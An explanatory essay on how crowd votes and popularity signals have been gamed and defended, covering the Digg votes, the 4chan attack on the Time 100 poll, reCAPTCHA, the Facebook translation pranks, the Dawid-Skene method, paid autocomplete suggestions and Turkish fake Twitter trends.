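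This is good evidence that Sybil attacks reached Digg's front page, but a poor measure of how often. The researchers had no list of known attackers to check against. SumUp also assumes that both people agree to a link, whereas a Digg user could follow anyone. Half of the 800 suspicious articles would be only 0.3% of all popular ones, but that figure excludes any attack by well-connected accounts or groups of friends. Most of the suspicious articles stood out because unusually many votes came from accounts outside the main connected network. Attackers had little reason to connect their accounts to that network, since Digg might not have considered those connections, but they would have had a reason if Digg had adopted SumUp.

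### What the defences cost

SumUp's main drawback is that it disadvantages people without connections. Accounts outside Digg's main network cast about 12% of all diggs, and a system that counts votes according to the voter's links would discard many of them. Some of those votes would be fake, but others would come from newcomers or from people who read Digg without following anyone. SumUp also does little against brigades, whose members may have had real friends on the site for years.

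Reddit used a defence called vote fuzzing. It displayed slightly false totals of upvotes and downvotes but told users that the difference between them was accurate. Fuzzing makes it harder for the owner of a fake account to tell whether the site has counted its vote. In July 2014, according to Glenski and colleagues, Reddit replaced the totals with a "semi-accurate" points system. This change left honest users with less information about how many people had voted on each side.

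Secrecy about the ranking formula has a similar drawback. It forces attackers to rely on trial and error, but it also makes it harder for researchers to check whether the ranking is fair. Chan and colleagues needed 11 months of snapshots to estimate what they could have read directly from a published formula.

A site can also refuse votes from new accounts, though honest new users would then have to wait before voting. This rule would have blocked the accounts in the Digg sample that voted on the day they were opened. It would do less against a seller like the New Zealand teenager, who bought accounts in bulk and could choose older ones.

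A site can also make the first few votes matter less. Miller proposed ranking posts by the proportion of votes that are positive, after adding one imaginary upvote and one imaginary downvote to each post. Ten fake upvotes would then lift a new post from 50% to 92%. He noted that a cautious site could add more imaginary votes. With 50 of each, the same ten upvotes would lift the post only to 55%. But this would weaken honest upvotes just as much, and in a small forum a good post may never receive more than ten.

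Deciding how to counter brigades is harder. A site could discount the votes of people who arrive together through the same outside link, since independent voters rarely do that. However, this would also discount the votes of people who arrive together because a newspaper or popular blog recommended an article, and who are really interested in it.

### Digg's two months in 2026

Digg gradually lost its importance, and in 2012 its new owners put editors in charge of the front page. Rose bought the site back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, and they relaunched it as a community where users could again post and vote. They expected fake accounts, and according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, the company planned to combine several kinds of verification and look for patterns typical of real people. Some communities might have required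 members to prove that they owned the product under discussion.

The site opened to the public on January 14, 2026 (TechSpot, 2026), and closed in mid-March. In a letter to users, its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers had arrived within hours of the launch. They had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a post there could help a website's search ranking even if nobody on Digg read it. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors' tools, but "none of it was enough," Mezzell wrote. He concluded that the company could no longer trust the votes and comments on the site.

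The letter gave no estimate of how many votes were fake. Mezzell also admitted that presenting Digg as an alternative to established platforms had been a losing strategy. That problem and the bots probably made each other worse, because almost every item on a new site with few real voters has few real votes to offset fake ones.

In a discussion of the closure on the technology site Slashdot, *Digg Relaunch Fails* (sdinfoserv, 2026), readers suggested charging for accounts. One thought the $10 fee at the forum Something Awful keeps out most spam. At that price fifty accounts would cost $500, compared with about $13 for fifty American text-message verifications. Another reader replied that somebody would still spend $5,000 on bots to advertise a product or discredit a vote. The fee would also deter many of the casual visitors that a new site needs.

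Digg instead changed whose behaviour it uses. By May 2026 Rose had become chief executive and the site had returned as an early test version of an AI news aggregator. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported that the site followed 1,000 people on X who work in AI research, investing or media, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Rose did not explain how the site would keep out bots. A spammer who opens fifty accounts gains no direct influence unless one of them gets onto the list, but an honest newcomer also has to get onto it to have any direct influence.

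## Polls, reCAPTCHA and crowd translation

Visitors to Digg and Reddit choose what to vote on, while other services ask the public a question and accept whichever answer gets enough support. In 2009 *Time* magazine let web users rank the world's most influential people, a security service called reCAPTCHA had them transcribe words from old books, and Facebook had volunteers translate its menus. Pranksters attacked all three within about fifteen months. They took control of the poll and the translations but failed against reCAPTCHA, largely because its users could not choose their questions.

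### The Time 100 poll

*Time*'s readers rated each candidate's influence on a scale from 1 to 100. One candidate was Christopher Poole, the 21-year-old founder of 4chan, who called himself moot. According to *Inside the precision hack* (2009), a post on the music technology blog Music Machinery, 4chan users noticed that anyone could cast a vote by opening a web address that contained the candidate's number and a rating. They wrote "autovoters", programs that opened such addresses repeatedly. They also planted links on other sites, so that fans of the Korean singer Rain might vote for moot just by visiting a fan forum.

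At first the server did not check that ratings fell between 1 and 100. The autovoters sent numbers outside that range, and moot's average reached 300% while every other candidate's fell below zero. *Time* deleted millions of votes and began to require that each vote include a code, computed by the poll's software from a secret phrase. But that software ran in every visitor's browser, and a member of the group soon found the phrase in it. *Time* also blocked any internet address that voted for the same candidate twice within 13 seconds, so the autovoters voted moot's rivals down between votes for him.

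One participant, who used the name Zombocom, found that he could send about 5,000 votes a minute without the server blocking him. He wrote two short scripts. One voted down any highly rated candidate outside a chosen group of 21, and the other moved those 21 up or down into the intended order. The first letters of the top 21 names then spelled "marblecake, also the game". Marblecake was a chat channel that some of the pranksters had used. Enthusiasm among 4chan's millions of visitors might have explained a win for moot, but not the order of all 21 names.

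On April 17, 2009, Music Machinery's *The Time Empire Strikes Back* reported that *Time* had added reCAPTCHA to the poll, which shut out the autovoters. Within a couple of hours, ordinary votes had scrambled the message into "mablre caelakosteghamm".

### One known word and one unknown word

A CAPTCHA is a test that people can pass and programs usually can't, such as reading distorted letters. reCAPTCHA used people's answers to transcribe words from scanned books and newspapers. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues explained in *reCAPTCHA* (*Science*, 2008) that two text-recognition programs first read each page. If the programs disagreed about a word, or the word wasn't in the dictionary, the system showed it to users beside a control word whose answer it already had.

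A user who typed the control word correctly passed the test, and the system recorded their answer for the unknown word as one vote. Each recognition program's reading counted as half a vote. An answer needed at least 2.5 votes, so two people were enough if they agreed with each other and with one of the programs. If the first three people agreed on an answer that neither program had given, the system accepted it and began using the word as a control word for other users.

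The answers reCAPTCHA accepted were accurate, although nobody there checked them one by one. On 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, the system got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for ordinary text recognition. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors, and the professional transcripts used for comparison had originally contained 189.

### The attempt to flood reCAPTCHA

The group first tried to read the images with its own recognition software but gave up after a few days. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) reports that the group then planned to type the control word correctly and enter "penis" for every unknown word. If enough people did this, the system would accept "penis" as the answer to many words and start using them as control words. An autovoter could then type the same answer every time and often pass.

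To do this, the volunteers had to guess which word was the control. They assumed it was the one that looked easier to read, but reCAPTCHA took its control words only from those that both recognition programs had failed to read. Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, commented on the blog that people who tried to pick out the control word did "a so-so job".

A greater obstacle was that reCAPTCHA sent each unknown word to several randomly chosen users. Luis von Ahn, who led the project, told the blog that it served over 400 million CAPTCHAs a week. The group solved only about 200,000 during the rest of the poll. Even if it had solved them all in one week and entered the agreed word every time, it would have supplied only 0.05% of that week's answers. The group could create a false control word only if the first three people to see a word were all members, and the chance of that was 0.0005³,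 or one in 8 billion. In its first year reCAPTCHA needed about 2.7 answers for each word it deciphered. At that rate, 400 million answers would cover about 150 million words, and the flood would probably not have corrupted any of them.

A flood 100 times as large would have supplied 5% of the answers and raised the chance to one in 8,000, enough to corrupt nearly 19,000 words a week. That fits von Ahn's estimate that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many answers to make any progress. He added that reCAPTCHA had other protections, and Maurer mentioned filters for people who always typed offensive words. A reader pointed out that the group could just as well have used an inoffensive word such as "cabbage".

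The *Science* paper had already called this kind of attack infeasible, because an attacker who guessed three control words at random would succeed once in 10¹⁵ tries. Those odds apply to a program that can't read the words, but 4chan's volunteers could read them. Random assignment was the better protection because it prevented the group from concentrating its answers on a few words.

### Two hundred thousand votes by hand

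The group could still choose its targets in the poll itself, so its members began solving CAPTCHAs by hand. They calculated that they needed 191,209 votes to restore the message. Zombocom's scripts could have sent that many in about 38 minutes. Members voting by hand managed about 200 votes a minute at their fastest, so they would have needed 16 hours.

They needed about 30,000 fewer votes once they worked out that *Time* rounded each candidate's average and broke ties by the number of votes. By using a few more quirks in the ranking, they needed about 46,000 fewer in total. The core group had about a dozen members, some of whom spent more than 40 hours voting. *Time* closed the poll on a Friday but left the voting addresses working, and the group finished the message the next day.

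On April 27, Time (2009) named moot the winner, with 16,794,368 votes and an average rating of 90. The magazine said its technical staff had stopped several attempts to hack the vote, but the acrostic remained. Its managing editor, Josh Tyrangiel, reminded doubters that this was an internet poll and said, "Doubting the results is kind of the point."

reCAPTCHA had cut the group's output from tens of millions of votes to about 200,000, but it did nothing about votes already in the total. Most of moot's 16.8 million probably dated from before *Time* added it. The day after the result, Scott C (2009), in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, asked on the service's forum how to protect a similar poll at ESPN. The reCAPTCHA team advised him to remove suspicious votes quickly but not instantly, and to let a suspected bot believe that its vote had counted. Like Reddit's vote fuzzing, this would make it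 harder for attackers to learn which of their methods worked.

A CAPTCHA also doesn't block human volunteers with a grudge. Maurer conceded that it would be little use in a poll of 100 people, because a single blog post asking readers to vote could swing the result.

### Obscene translations on Facebook

Facebook was available only in English until 2008, when it asked its users to translate it. Lenihan (2011) described the process in *Join Our Community of Translators*, a study of the Irish version. Anyone who added the Translations application to their profile became a translator, and Facebook did not test whether they knew the language. Volunteers proposed translations of each phrase and voted on one another's proposals. About 1,500 people translated the site into Spanish in less than a month. By May 2010, about 300,000 people had taken part across 108 languages, an average of fewer than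 3,000 per language.

In July 2010 members of a Turkish forum, Inci Sözlük, agreed on obscene wordings for Facebook's Turkish translation and voted for them together. According to The Register's *Turkish pranksters load Facebook Translate with swears* (2010), they replaced the Turkish for "like" with a swear word. They also changed the notice that a message had failed because the recipient was offline, giving the sender's "tiny penis" as the reason instead. Softpedia's *Turkish system messages poisoned with bad words* (2010) reported that Facebook's software accepted a new wording automatically once it had enough votes. Facebook staff reversed the changes and temporarily disabled the translation application in several languages.

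Phrases in the Spanish version changed too. Cluley, in *Happy bitchday from Facebook*, described a colleague in Madrid who found an English insult where Facebook usually announced birthdays. Other phrases had been replaced with Turkish ones, and Gawker's *Did Facebook Just Get Hacked?* showed that some of these contained the word "inci". WeLiveSecurity's *incidents on facebook* (2010) took the Turkish as a sign of where the culprits came from, and stressed that they had not broken into anything. Facebook didn't test whether voters knew Spanish, so people who didn't speak it could change the Spanish site.

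None of these reports gives the number of votes a change required. But the forum's members only had to outnumber the volunteers voting on a particular phrase, and few people have a reason to keep voting on a phrase that already has a good translation. Facebook had about 500 million users at the time, and they constantly saw the word "like", but probably few of them voted on its translation.

Rik Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro, who followed the attack as it happened, said that a service should check what users submit before publishing it, and that criminals could have inserted web addresses instead of swear words. *Community Translation on a Social Network* (Wong, Grimm and colleagues, 2013), a Facebook patent application that builds on filings from 2007 and 2008, proposed weighting each vote by how highly other members had rated the voter's own translations. This would have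 reduced the influence of a crowd of newcomers, but a patient group could have raised its ratings by praising its own members' translations. It is unclear whether Facebook used such weights in 2010, but if it did, they failed to stop the attack. Whatever Facebook changed afterwards did not stop pranksters from voting bogus phrases into the French version in January 2011 (The Register, 2011).

### Estimating answers and error rates together

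Researchers who collect labels for machine learning face the same problem as Facebook. Several people label each item, they sometimes disagree, and nobody knows the right answer. A majority vote treats all labelers as equally reliable. Control items can identify the unreliable labelers, but somebody has to supply the correct answers to those items first.

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating contributors' error rates without known answers. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, based on the votes. It then compares each contributor's labels with these answers to estimate that person's error rates, and uses the rates to work out new answers, giving more weight to reliable people. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The full method keeps a probability for every possible answer, and separate error rates for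 each kind of item, because a person might often mistake cats for dogs but never dogs for cats.

Suppose nine people label 100 photos as cat or dog. Five are honest, and each independently mislabels 10% of the photos. The other four have agreed to give the wrong answer every time. A majority vote among the five honest people would get about 99 photos right. When all nine vote, the correct answer wins only if all five honest people are right, which happens on 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the photos.

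A simplified Dawid-Skene calculation, which picks one answer per photo in each round, starts with those 59 correct answers and 41 wrong ones. An honest person agrees with 69 of them, the 59 correct ones and the ten on photos that person got wrong. A colluder agrees with only 41. The method therefore estimates their accuracy, p, at 69% and 41%, and weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.80 for an honest person and −0.36 for a colluder. Because a colluder's weight is negative, their vote for "cat" counts as evidence for "dog".

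On a photo that one honest person got wrong, the correct answer lost the first vote by five to four. It now scores 4 × 0.80 = 3.2, while the wrong answer scores 0.80 − 4 × 0.36 = −0.64. After another round, the method gets nearly every photo right.

With four honest people and five colluders, the same procedure gives the opposite result:

| | Five honest, four colluding | Four honest, five colluding |
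|---|---|---|
| Correct photos, majority vote | 59 | 0 |
| Correct photos, Dawid-Skene | 100 | 0 |
| Final estimate of an honest person's accuracy | 90% | 10% |
| Final estimate of a colluder's accuracy | 0% | 100% |

The labels alone can't show which group is lying. They fit equally well with five people always being right and four nearly always wrong, or with the five always being wrong and the four nearly always right. The method arrives at the first explanation because it starts from the majority. A chatbot that learns from its users' labels has the same problem if most of the people labelling are trolls.

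Control items would expose these five colluders, who would get every one wrong, but not colluders who lie selectively. Suppose there are again five honest people and four colluders, but the colluders label 97 photos correctly and lie together about the other three. Unless one of those three is a control item, they pass every check. A majority vote would still give the right answer on each of the three photos 59% of the time. Dawid-Skene, however, would estimate the colluders' accuracy at about 98% and the honest people's at about 89%, so the four would outvote the five on all three photos, even when all five were right.

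## Search autocomplete

A search engine's autocomplete feature uses people's searches to suggest how the next person might finish a query. Searchers are therefore casting a kind of vote, though most don't realise it, unlike the volunteers who translated Facebook. Autocomplete requires no account, so anyone who can type a search can try to influence it. By 2017, companies in the United States and China were selling places on the list of suggestions.

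### From searches to suggestions

A search engine logs the queries it receives. When someone starts typing, its software finds common queries that match the letters so far and displays a few of them. Google says on its help page that it also considers the language and location of the search, the user's own past searches, and rising interest in a topic. Rising interest can outweigh total popularity. Google explains in a blog post that people probably search for a basketball team more often than for any one of its games, but that after a big win the software may suggest searches about that game. Google doesn't disclose how much each factor counts, so outsiders can't tell how much a short burst of searches would raise a new phrase's ranking among the suggestions.

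In *Responsible epistemic technologies*, the philosophers Miller and Record describe a feedback loop. Some users pick a suggestion because they see it, the log records their choice as another search, and the suggestion becomes more likely to reappear. A suggestion planted with fake searches might therefore keep its place after those searches stop.

A small group can change the autocomplete suggestions for a query that few people search for. In 2013 an Israeli man won a defamation case against Google over the suggestions that appeared with his name. His lawyers had manipulated autocomplete until it suggested "takes chocolate milk" after the judge's name, and claimed that they could easily have made it suggest "takes bribe".

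Faking a search takes much less work than Google bombing, because it requires only a browser instead of links from many different websites. Fake searches are also harder for outsiders to find. Tatum could count the links to Bush's biography because links are public, but only the search company can see its query log.

### Suggestions for sale

In *Game of Missuggestions*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference, Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018) investigated the trade in autocomplete suggestions. They contacted several sellers and found three ways of producing fake searches.

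Some sellers paid people to search for the customer's phrase, click on the customer's website and then click on another link there. If a customer wanted to reach one region, the seller could hire people who lived there. Other sellers supplied software that ran searches automatically in the customer's browser. These customers earned points by running searches for one another and used them to promote their own phrases.

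The third method used people who had not agreed to take part. Website owners added a short script to their pages that made visitors' browsers send searches in the background. The team found about 10,000 sites with one such script. The *Time* pranksters had used a similar trick to make fans of the singer Rain vote for moot. With all three methods, the searches came from many ordinary internet addresses, so blocking a few addresses would not have stopped them.

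The three American sellers on the researchers' list charged between $370 a month and a flat fee of $2,500, and two Chinese ones charged between $1 and $20 a day. The researchers bought a promotion from the cheapest American seller. They recorded visits to their test website from 102 computers in 78 places, at an average of only 5.4 visits a day. Within a month, their phrase was the first autocomplete suggestion.

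That is about 160 visits, or $2.30 each at the seller's list price. This was a single test, and the paper does not report how many genuine searches the phrase competed with. Other customers mostly bought rare phrases. Manipulated suggestions for which the team could find search volumes averaged 584 searches a month, or about 19 a day, and some of those searches may have been fake.

The researchers estimated that clicks from an average manipulated suggestion were worth $95 a month to the buyer, much less than the American sellers charged. Buyers may still have profited if each new customer was worth far more than a click, as a borrower is to a lender. Some people would also have noticed the product's name in the list without searching for it.

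### Finding manipulation without the logs

The team wanted to know how common this was. They had no search logs in which to find the fake searches, so they looked for suggestions that seemed out of place. From February 9 to May 9, 2017, their program entered more than a million popular search phrases into the autocomplete services of Google, Bing and Yahoo, then entered the resulting suggestions as new queries. It collected 114 million different query-suggestion pairs.

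Running a web search for every pair would have taken too long and burdened the search engines, so the detector worked in two steps. It first compared the meanings of the query and the suggestion using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists.

One of the paper's examples is the query "online backup free download", for which Google suggested "strongvault online backup free download". Strongvault was a program that installed adware and hijacked browsers. Its name seldom appeared near the other words in ordinary text, and the suggestion's similarity score was 0.43, according to the slides from Wang and colleagues' conference talk. "Online backup software free download" scored 0.96, but the same query with the well-known software brand Norton added scored only 0.49. Similarity in meaning alone therefore could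 not reliably distinguish a paid-for suggestion of an obscure product from a suggestion of a famous one that people really searched for.

The first step left about a million suspicious pairs. In the second, the program ran a web search for each one and compared the results with those for the original query. Norton appeared often in the top 20 results for "online backup free download", while Strongvault was not even in the top 100. The program also checked how many pages the search engine found and how popular those websites were. A manipulator can fake thousands of searches for a product, but creating thousands of web pages about it and getting them onto reputable sites is much harder.

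The detector flagged about 460,000 pairs of queries and suggestions. The paper counts 383,000 manipulated suggestions, probably because some appeared under more than one query. The team put the share of manipulated suggestions at 0.48% or more on Google, 0.37% on Bing and 0.2% on Yahoo. More than 500 queries about payday loans had manipulated suggestions, some of which named particular lenders. Google had banned advertisements for payday loans, so these lenders had reached its users through autocomplete instead.

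On Google, a manipulated suggestion lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for a legitimate one. Both averages may be too low, because the data cover only three months and exclude any time a suggestion existed before or after that period.

### How far to trust the count

The researchers trained and tested the detector on just 150 manipulated suggestions and 300 legitimate ones. They took the manipulated examples from the websites of companies that displayed them as proof of success, then checked them by hand. In tests on this set, the detector found 96% of the manipulated suggestions, and 96% of the suggestions it flagged were manipulated.

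The team also inspected 1,000 pairs from the main collection by hand and judged 95.4% of the detector's findings correct. However, they used nearly the same criteria as the detector, counting a suggestion as manipulated if it promoted something too obscure to rank for the original query and conflicted with what the searcher wanted. Their agreement with the detector shows that it applied this definition well, but not that anyone had faked searches. A small company with loyal customers who often search for its name could produce the same pattern.

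Wang and colleagues admit that their findings are "difficult to be verified". The 0.48% figure is therefore best read as the share of Google's suggestions that resembled those on sale. As an estimate of manipulation, it may be too high if many obscure products appeared legitimately. It may also be too low, because the detector would miss a planted suggestion that fitted the query and led to many web pages.

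Search companies could use their logs to check for manipulation. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier team with access to such logs started from known manipulations and traced the other searches by the same promoters. That team inspected only 3,000 terms, and promoters could evade the method by repeatedly changing their IP addresses.

### Harmful suggestions that nobody planted

Many of the suggestions that have caused scandals were probably not the result of an organised effort. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, a former first lady of Germany, sued Google because it suggested words such as "escort" and "prostitute" after her name. Google argued in such cases that its suggestions only reflected what people searched for. That may well have been true, because people who hear a rumour often search for it to check whether it is correct. Autocomplete then shows the rumour to others who only wanted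 to know who Wulff was, and some of them click on it.

The same loop can spread prejudice. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, recounts that Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" in 2016. Over the following 12 months, people asked such questions roughly 10% less often than in the 12 months before the removal. This suggests that autocomplete had been prompting some of the searches it was supposed to predict. However, this compares only two years, and news coverage of the scandal may have raised the earlier figure.

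Slanderous or demeaning suggestions are much more common in searches about people than the overall figure for manipulation might imply. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, tested 33 queries about individuals and groups, such as "the French are", on four search engines. He repeated them for a total of 1,117 searches, which returned 5,365 suggestions. Nearly one in five was slanderous or demeaning. He had chosen queries likely to attract insults, so this share is not an estimate for autocomplete as a whole.

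Sometimes outsiders can't tell the two kinds apart. After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, Hiemstra collected Google's suggestions for Floyd's name as possible disinformation, but acknowledged that deliberate manipulation was hard to prove in that case.

### Why one filter does not catch both

Wang and colleagues' detector would probably not flag "are Jews evil". The suggestion uses common words, and the web has many pages about antisemitism, so it would not look like an obscure product with few search results. Bettina Wulff's case is similar because newspapers had written about the rumours, and a search for her name alone could lead to those articles. A search company that checked its logs for bots or paid workers would also find nothing wrong if the searches came from curious people.

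A filter for offensive content could block "prostitute" after a person's name, or "takes bribe" after a judge's name if a group had planted it, without any information about who had searched for them. But it would miss "strongvault online backup free download", which contains nothing offensive. To recognise that suggestion as a problem, the filter would need information about the product, the search results or the source of the searches.

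Miller and Record distinguish organised attacks, damaging stereotypes and libel against individuals, and argue that search companies should remove all three. They doubt that software can do this alone, because the same words may be defamatory in one context and accurate in another. Removing too much is also a problem, and Google concedes that its cautious treatment of names blocks some predictions that don't break its rules.

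### Google's rules in 2026

Google bans hateful, sexually explicit, violent and vulgar predictions, among others. It also bans disparaging or sensitive terms next to a named person, claims for or against a politician or party, and unsupported accusations of serious wrongdoing. Its software tries to block such predictions before they appear, and its staff remove those that get through, together with close variations. Catching them all is difficult. Hiemstra notes that Google was still suggesting many similar phrases two years after it removed "are Jews evil".

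Google's rules for autocomplete don't mention fake searches, but its broader rules cover them. Its policies for search features prohibit coordinated behaviour meant to deceive and content that mainly advertises a product. Its spam policies forbid sending Google automated queries without permission, and they define spam broadly enough to include other attempts to manipulate its search systems. The ban on automated queries would apply to bots and scripts, but paid workers who type searches by hand would fall only under the other rules.

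*Google Tests Method To Report Autocomplete Suggestions* (Search Engine Roundtable, February 2017) covered the first trial of a link for reporting offensive suggestions. Users can now report a prediction directly from the search box, or fill out a separate form if they think it is illegal. Google warns that it might not remove a reported prediction. Reports are also better suited to catching insults than advertising, because a user who sees an unfamiliar product in the list has no obvious reason to suspect that someone paid to put it there.

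No later study appears to have repeated the 2017 count on a similar scale, so it is unclear whether Google's defences have reduced manipulation since then. Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) instead examined what users want. Participants wanted more transparency and personal controls, such as word filters, but a personal filter would hide an unwanted suggestion only from the user who set it.

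### Suggestions without a query log

Hiemstra proposed taking suggestions from the anchor text of links instead of from a log of searches. He tested both methods on 952 real queries from 2006. Each method scored 1 if the full query came first in its list, a half if second, a third if third, and so on. After a user had typed two words, anchor text averaged 0.415 and the log 0.354, but after three letters, anchor text averaged only 0.066 and the log 0.135. The comparison was uneven because he had 46 million phrases from links and only 3.3 million from the log.

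This design would make fake searches useless, and curious people could no longer turn a rumour into a suggestion just by searching for it. But Hiemstra acknowledged that manipulators could target links instead. He accepted any phrase that occurred at least 15 times in the links, and Google bombers had gathered far more links than that. He also acknowledged that suggestions taken from links might be slower to reflect the news.

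## Trending lists on Twitter

In 2008 Twitter, which renamed itself X in 2023, introduced a list of "trends", the words, phrases and hashtags (labels beginning with #) that many people had suddenly started using. Millions of people could see a phrase on the list, and Twitter sold places on it to advertisers by the day. From 2015, operators in Turkey used fake tweets to get their customers' phrases onto the list, usually deleting the tweets before the phrases appeared.

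### Counting bursts

Users accused Twitter of censoring WikiLeaks because #wikileaks was missing from its trending list. Twitter explained in 2010 that the list showed topics people were discussing more than before, even if other topics were more popular, and that conversation about WikiLeaks wasn't increasing fast enough compared with an average day. Earlier that year, according to OpenNet Initiative's *#iranelection Censored?*, Justin Bieber fans had made a similar accusation after Twitter changed its algorithm.

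Twitter kept its exact formula secret, but its data team described the general method, burst detection. A program counts how often a phrase appears in each short interval and uses past counts to estimate how often it should appear. If the count exceeds the estimate by much more than chance would explain, the program reports a trend. The simplest version assumes that people mention a phrase independently of one another, in which case the typical random variation is about the square root of the expected count.

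Suppose a group adds 400 tweets in five minutes to each of three phrases:

| Phrase | Expected mentions | Typical variation | Mentions with 400 added | Excess, in multiples of typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New slogan | 1 | 1 | 401 | 400 |
| Minor topic | 100 | 10 | 500 | 40 |
| Major topic | 10,000 | 100 | 10,400 | 4 |

The major topic has 26 times as many mentions as the slogan, but the slogan's score is 100 times higher. The group would have to add 40,000 tweets to the major topic to give it the same score. A manipulator therefore does best to invent a phrase nobody has used and have every account post it at once.

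Honest movements that grow slowly are at a disadvantage. In 2011 Gilad Lotan of the analytics company SocialFlow studied why Occupy Wall Street, a protest against economic inequality, trended less than its supporters expected. According to Nieman Lab (2011), he concluded that steady growth had hurt its chances because each day's tweets raised the level that the next day's had to exceed. #OccupyBoston trended in several American cities but never in Boston.

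A program could filter out many short bursts by waiting an hour to see whether interest in a phrase lasted, but it would then report an earthquake an hour late.

### Post, trend, delete

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) described how the Turkish operators worked. An operator controlled hundreds or thousands of accounts. At an agreed moment, each account posted one tweet containing the customer's phrase and random dictionary words added by software, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel" in translation. The tweets made no sense to a reader but got past Twitter's spam filters.

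Twitter updated the list every five minutes, and the phrase usually entered near the top. The operator deleted the tweets within minutes of posting them. In 71% of the cases that the researchers could time, every attack tweet in their sample was gone before the phrase reached the list.

Deleting the tweets meant that nobody could report them as spam and that researchers who later searched for the phrase would not find them. It also meant that users who clicked on the trend saw an almost empty page, where the customer could post the first message, as betting sites often did.

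The attack worked because Twitter's software calculated trends without checking whether the tweets still existed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something and then relies on that check after the thing has changed. Elmas and colleagues thought Reddit was probably resistant to this attack because withdrawing a vote there lowers the current total.

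### Finding tweets that no longer exist

The researchers first created a honeypot, an account meant to attract the attackers. They signed it up for a service that offered free followers in return for the account's password. Fake trends had advertised this service, so the team suspected it of supplying accounts for the attacks. Over the next six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets promoting phrases that were about to trend.

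To measure the scale of the attacks, the team used an Internet Archive collection of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded when users deleted them. They combined this with a list of everything that had trended in Turkey since July 2013. They picked one trend per day from those with enough tweets to judge, 2,010 in total, and examined the first ten tweets containing each. They labelled 182 of these trends as products of the attack, the earliest from June 2015.

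After labelling another 4,255 trends, the researchers trained a simple classifier. It flagged a trend if the sample contained at least four deleted tweets about it made of random words, and if users had deleted more than 45% of all such tweets about it. Because the sample covered 1% of tweets, four in the sample correspond to roughly 400 on Twitter. In tests on trends it had not seen, the classifier found 98.9% of the fake ones and flagged no genuine ones. The people who labelled those trends had also looked for bursts of deleted random-word tweets, so the test mainly shows that the classifier could reproduce their judgement. But the honeypot gives independent evidence that such tweets came from an organised network.

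The classifier found 19,485 different fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that promoted them. It probably missed many others. If the archive selected tweets at random, an attack with 400 tweets had a 57% chance of leaving at least four in the sample, and an attack with 200 had a 14% chance.

In the summer of 2019, the team also recorded the trends list every five minutes. On an average day, fake trends made up 47.5% of the phrases that reached Turkey's top five and 19.7% of those that reached the worldwide top ten. Turkish operators could affect the worldwide list because it also rewarded sudden bursts. The team found no clear cases of the same attack in other countries at that time.

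When an ordinary trend reached the list, the median age of the tweets about it was 63 minutes. For fake trends, it was about five minutes. Fake trends also stayed on the list longer, for a median of 105 minutes compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten. They mostly appeared at night, while ordinary trends tended to appear in the morning with the news. The operators may have chosen the night because there was less competition or because more people were browsing.

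The researchers estimated that 94.8% of attacks succeeded. That is probably too high, because small attacks were more likely to fail and less likely to show up in the sample. Some failures were the operators' fault. One operator typed the customer's hashtag twice in a row, which made it too long to trend.

### Real people's accounts

Many of the accounts belonged to real people who still used them. The team examined 1,031 accounts that were active in March 2019 and judged that 486 contained original, recent tweets by a human. These people's politics often conflicted with what their accounts had posted and deleted. Of the users who had tweeted an opposition candidate's slogan, 43 had accounts that had also promoted "We Love Erdoğan", in support of Turkey's president. The researchers contacted 13 owners outside Twitter and confirmed that someone else had partial control of their accounts. Some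 owners hadn't known, while others felt helpless or didn't think it mattered because the tweets disappeared so quickly.

Such accounts are hard for bot detectors to catch. A detector that examines profiles has only the person's ordinary tweets to analyze, because the operator has deleted the others. One that examines connections between accounts, like the SumUp system for counting votes, finds connections to real friends. Twitter could not ban these accounts without punishing the victims.

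The operators worked for anyone who paid. Elmas and colleagues sorted 6,566 fake trends from 2019 by topic. About a third were advertisements, mostly for betting sites. There were also 1,219 appeals to the government, such as requests for jobs for food engineers, and 802 political trends. One network of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the ruling party and 80 for the main opposition party. The team also cites a 2013 headline that gave Twitter's price for a promoted trend as $200,000 and a 2020 BBC headline that gave the price of a fake one in one country as about £150.

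### How a fake trend becomes a real one

A fake trend can attract genuine tweets, much as a false upvote attracts honest ones, and the genuine tweets remain after the operator deletes the tweets that started the trend. Elmas and colleagues compared three hashtags. One advertised a café in Samsun, and nobody joined in. Another supported Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition candidate in Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election. Fake accounts started it at 5:11 p.m., but popular users then adopted it and received many retweets.

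İmamoğlu's opponents also used the method. After he won the first vote in March, government supporters promoted the hashtag #ÇünküÇaldılar ("Because They Stole") to accuse his side of stealing votes. The rival candidate joined in, and mainstream media presented the slogan as a grassroots campaign. On June 19, four days before the rerun, which İmamoğlu also won, fake trends made up 68.4% of Turkey's top five, the highest share that summer.

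The third hashtag was #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians Get Out"), which fake accounts pushed onto the list on September 3, 2018. It set off a national controversy, and several academic studies later treated it as a spontaneous expression of public opinion. According to one doctoral thesis, social media users had started it because they feared a new wave of migration. These researchers could not see the deleted tweets. Most of the tweets they could see may have been sincere, but someone with a network of fake and hijacked accounts had chosen the subject.

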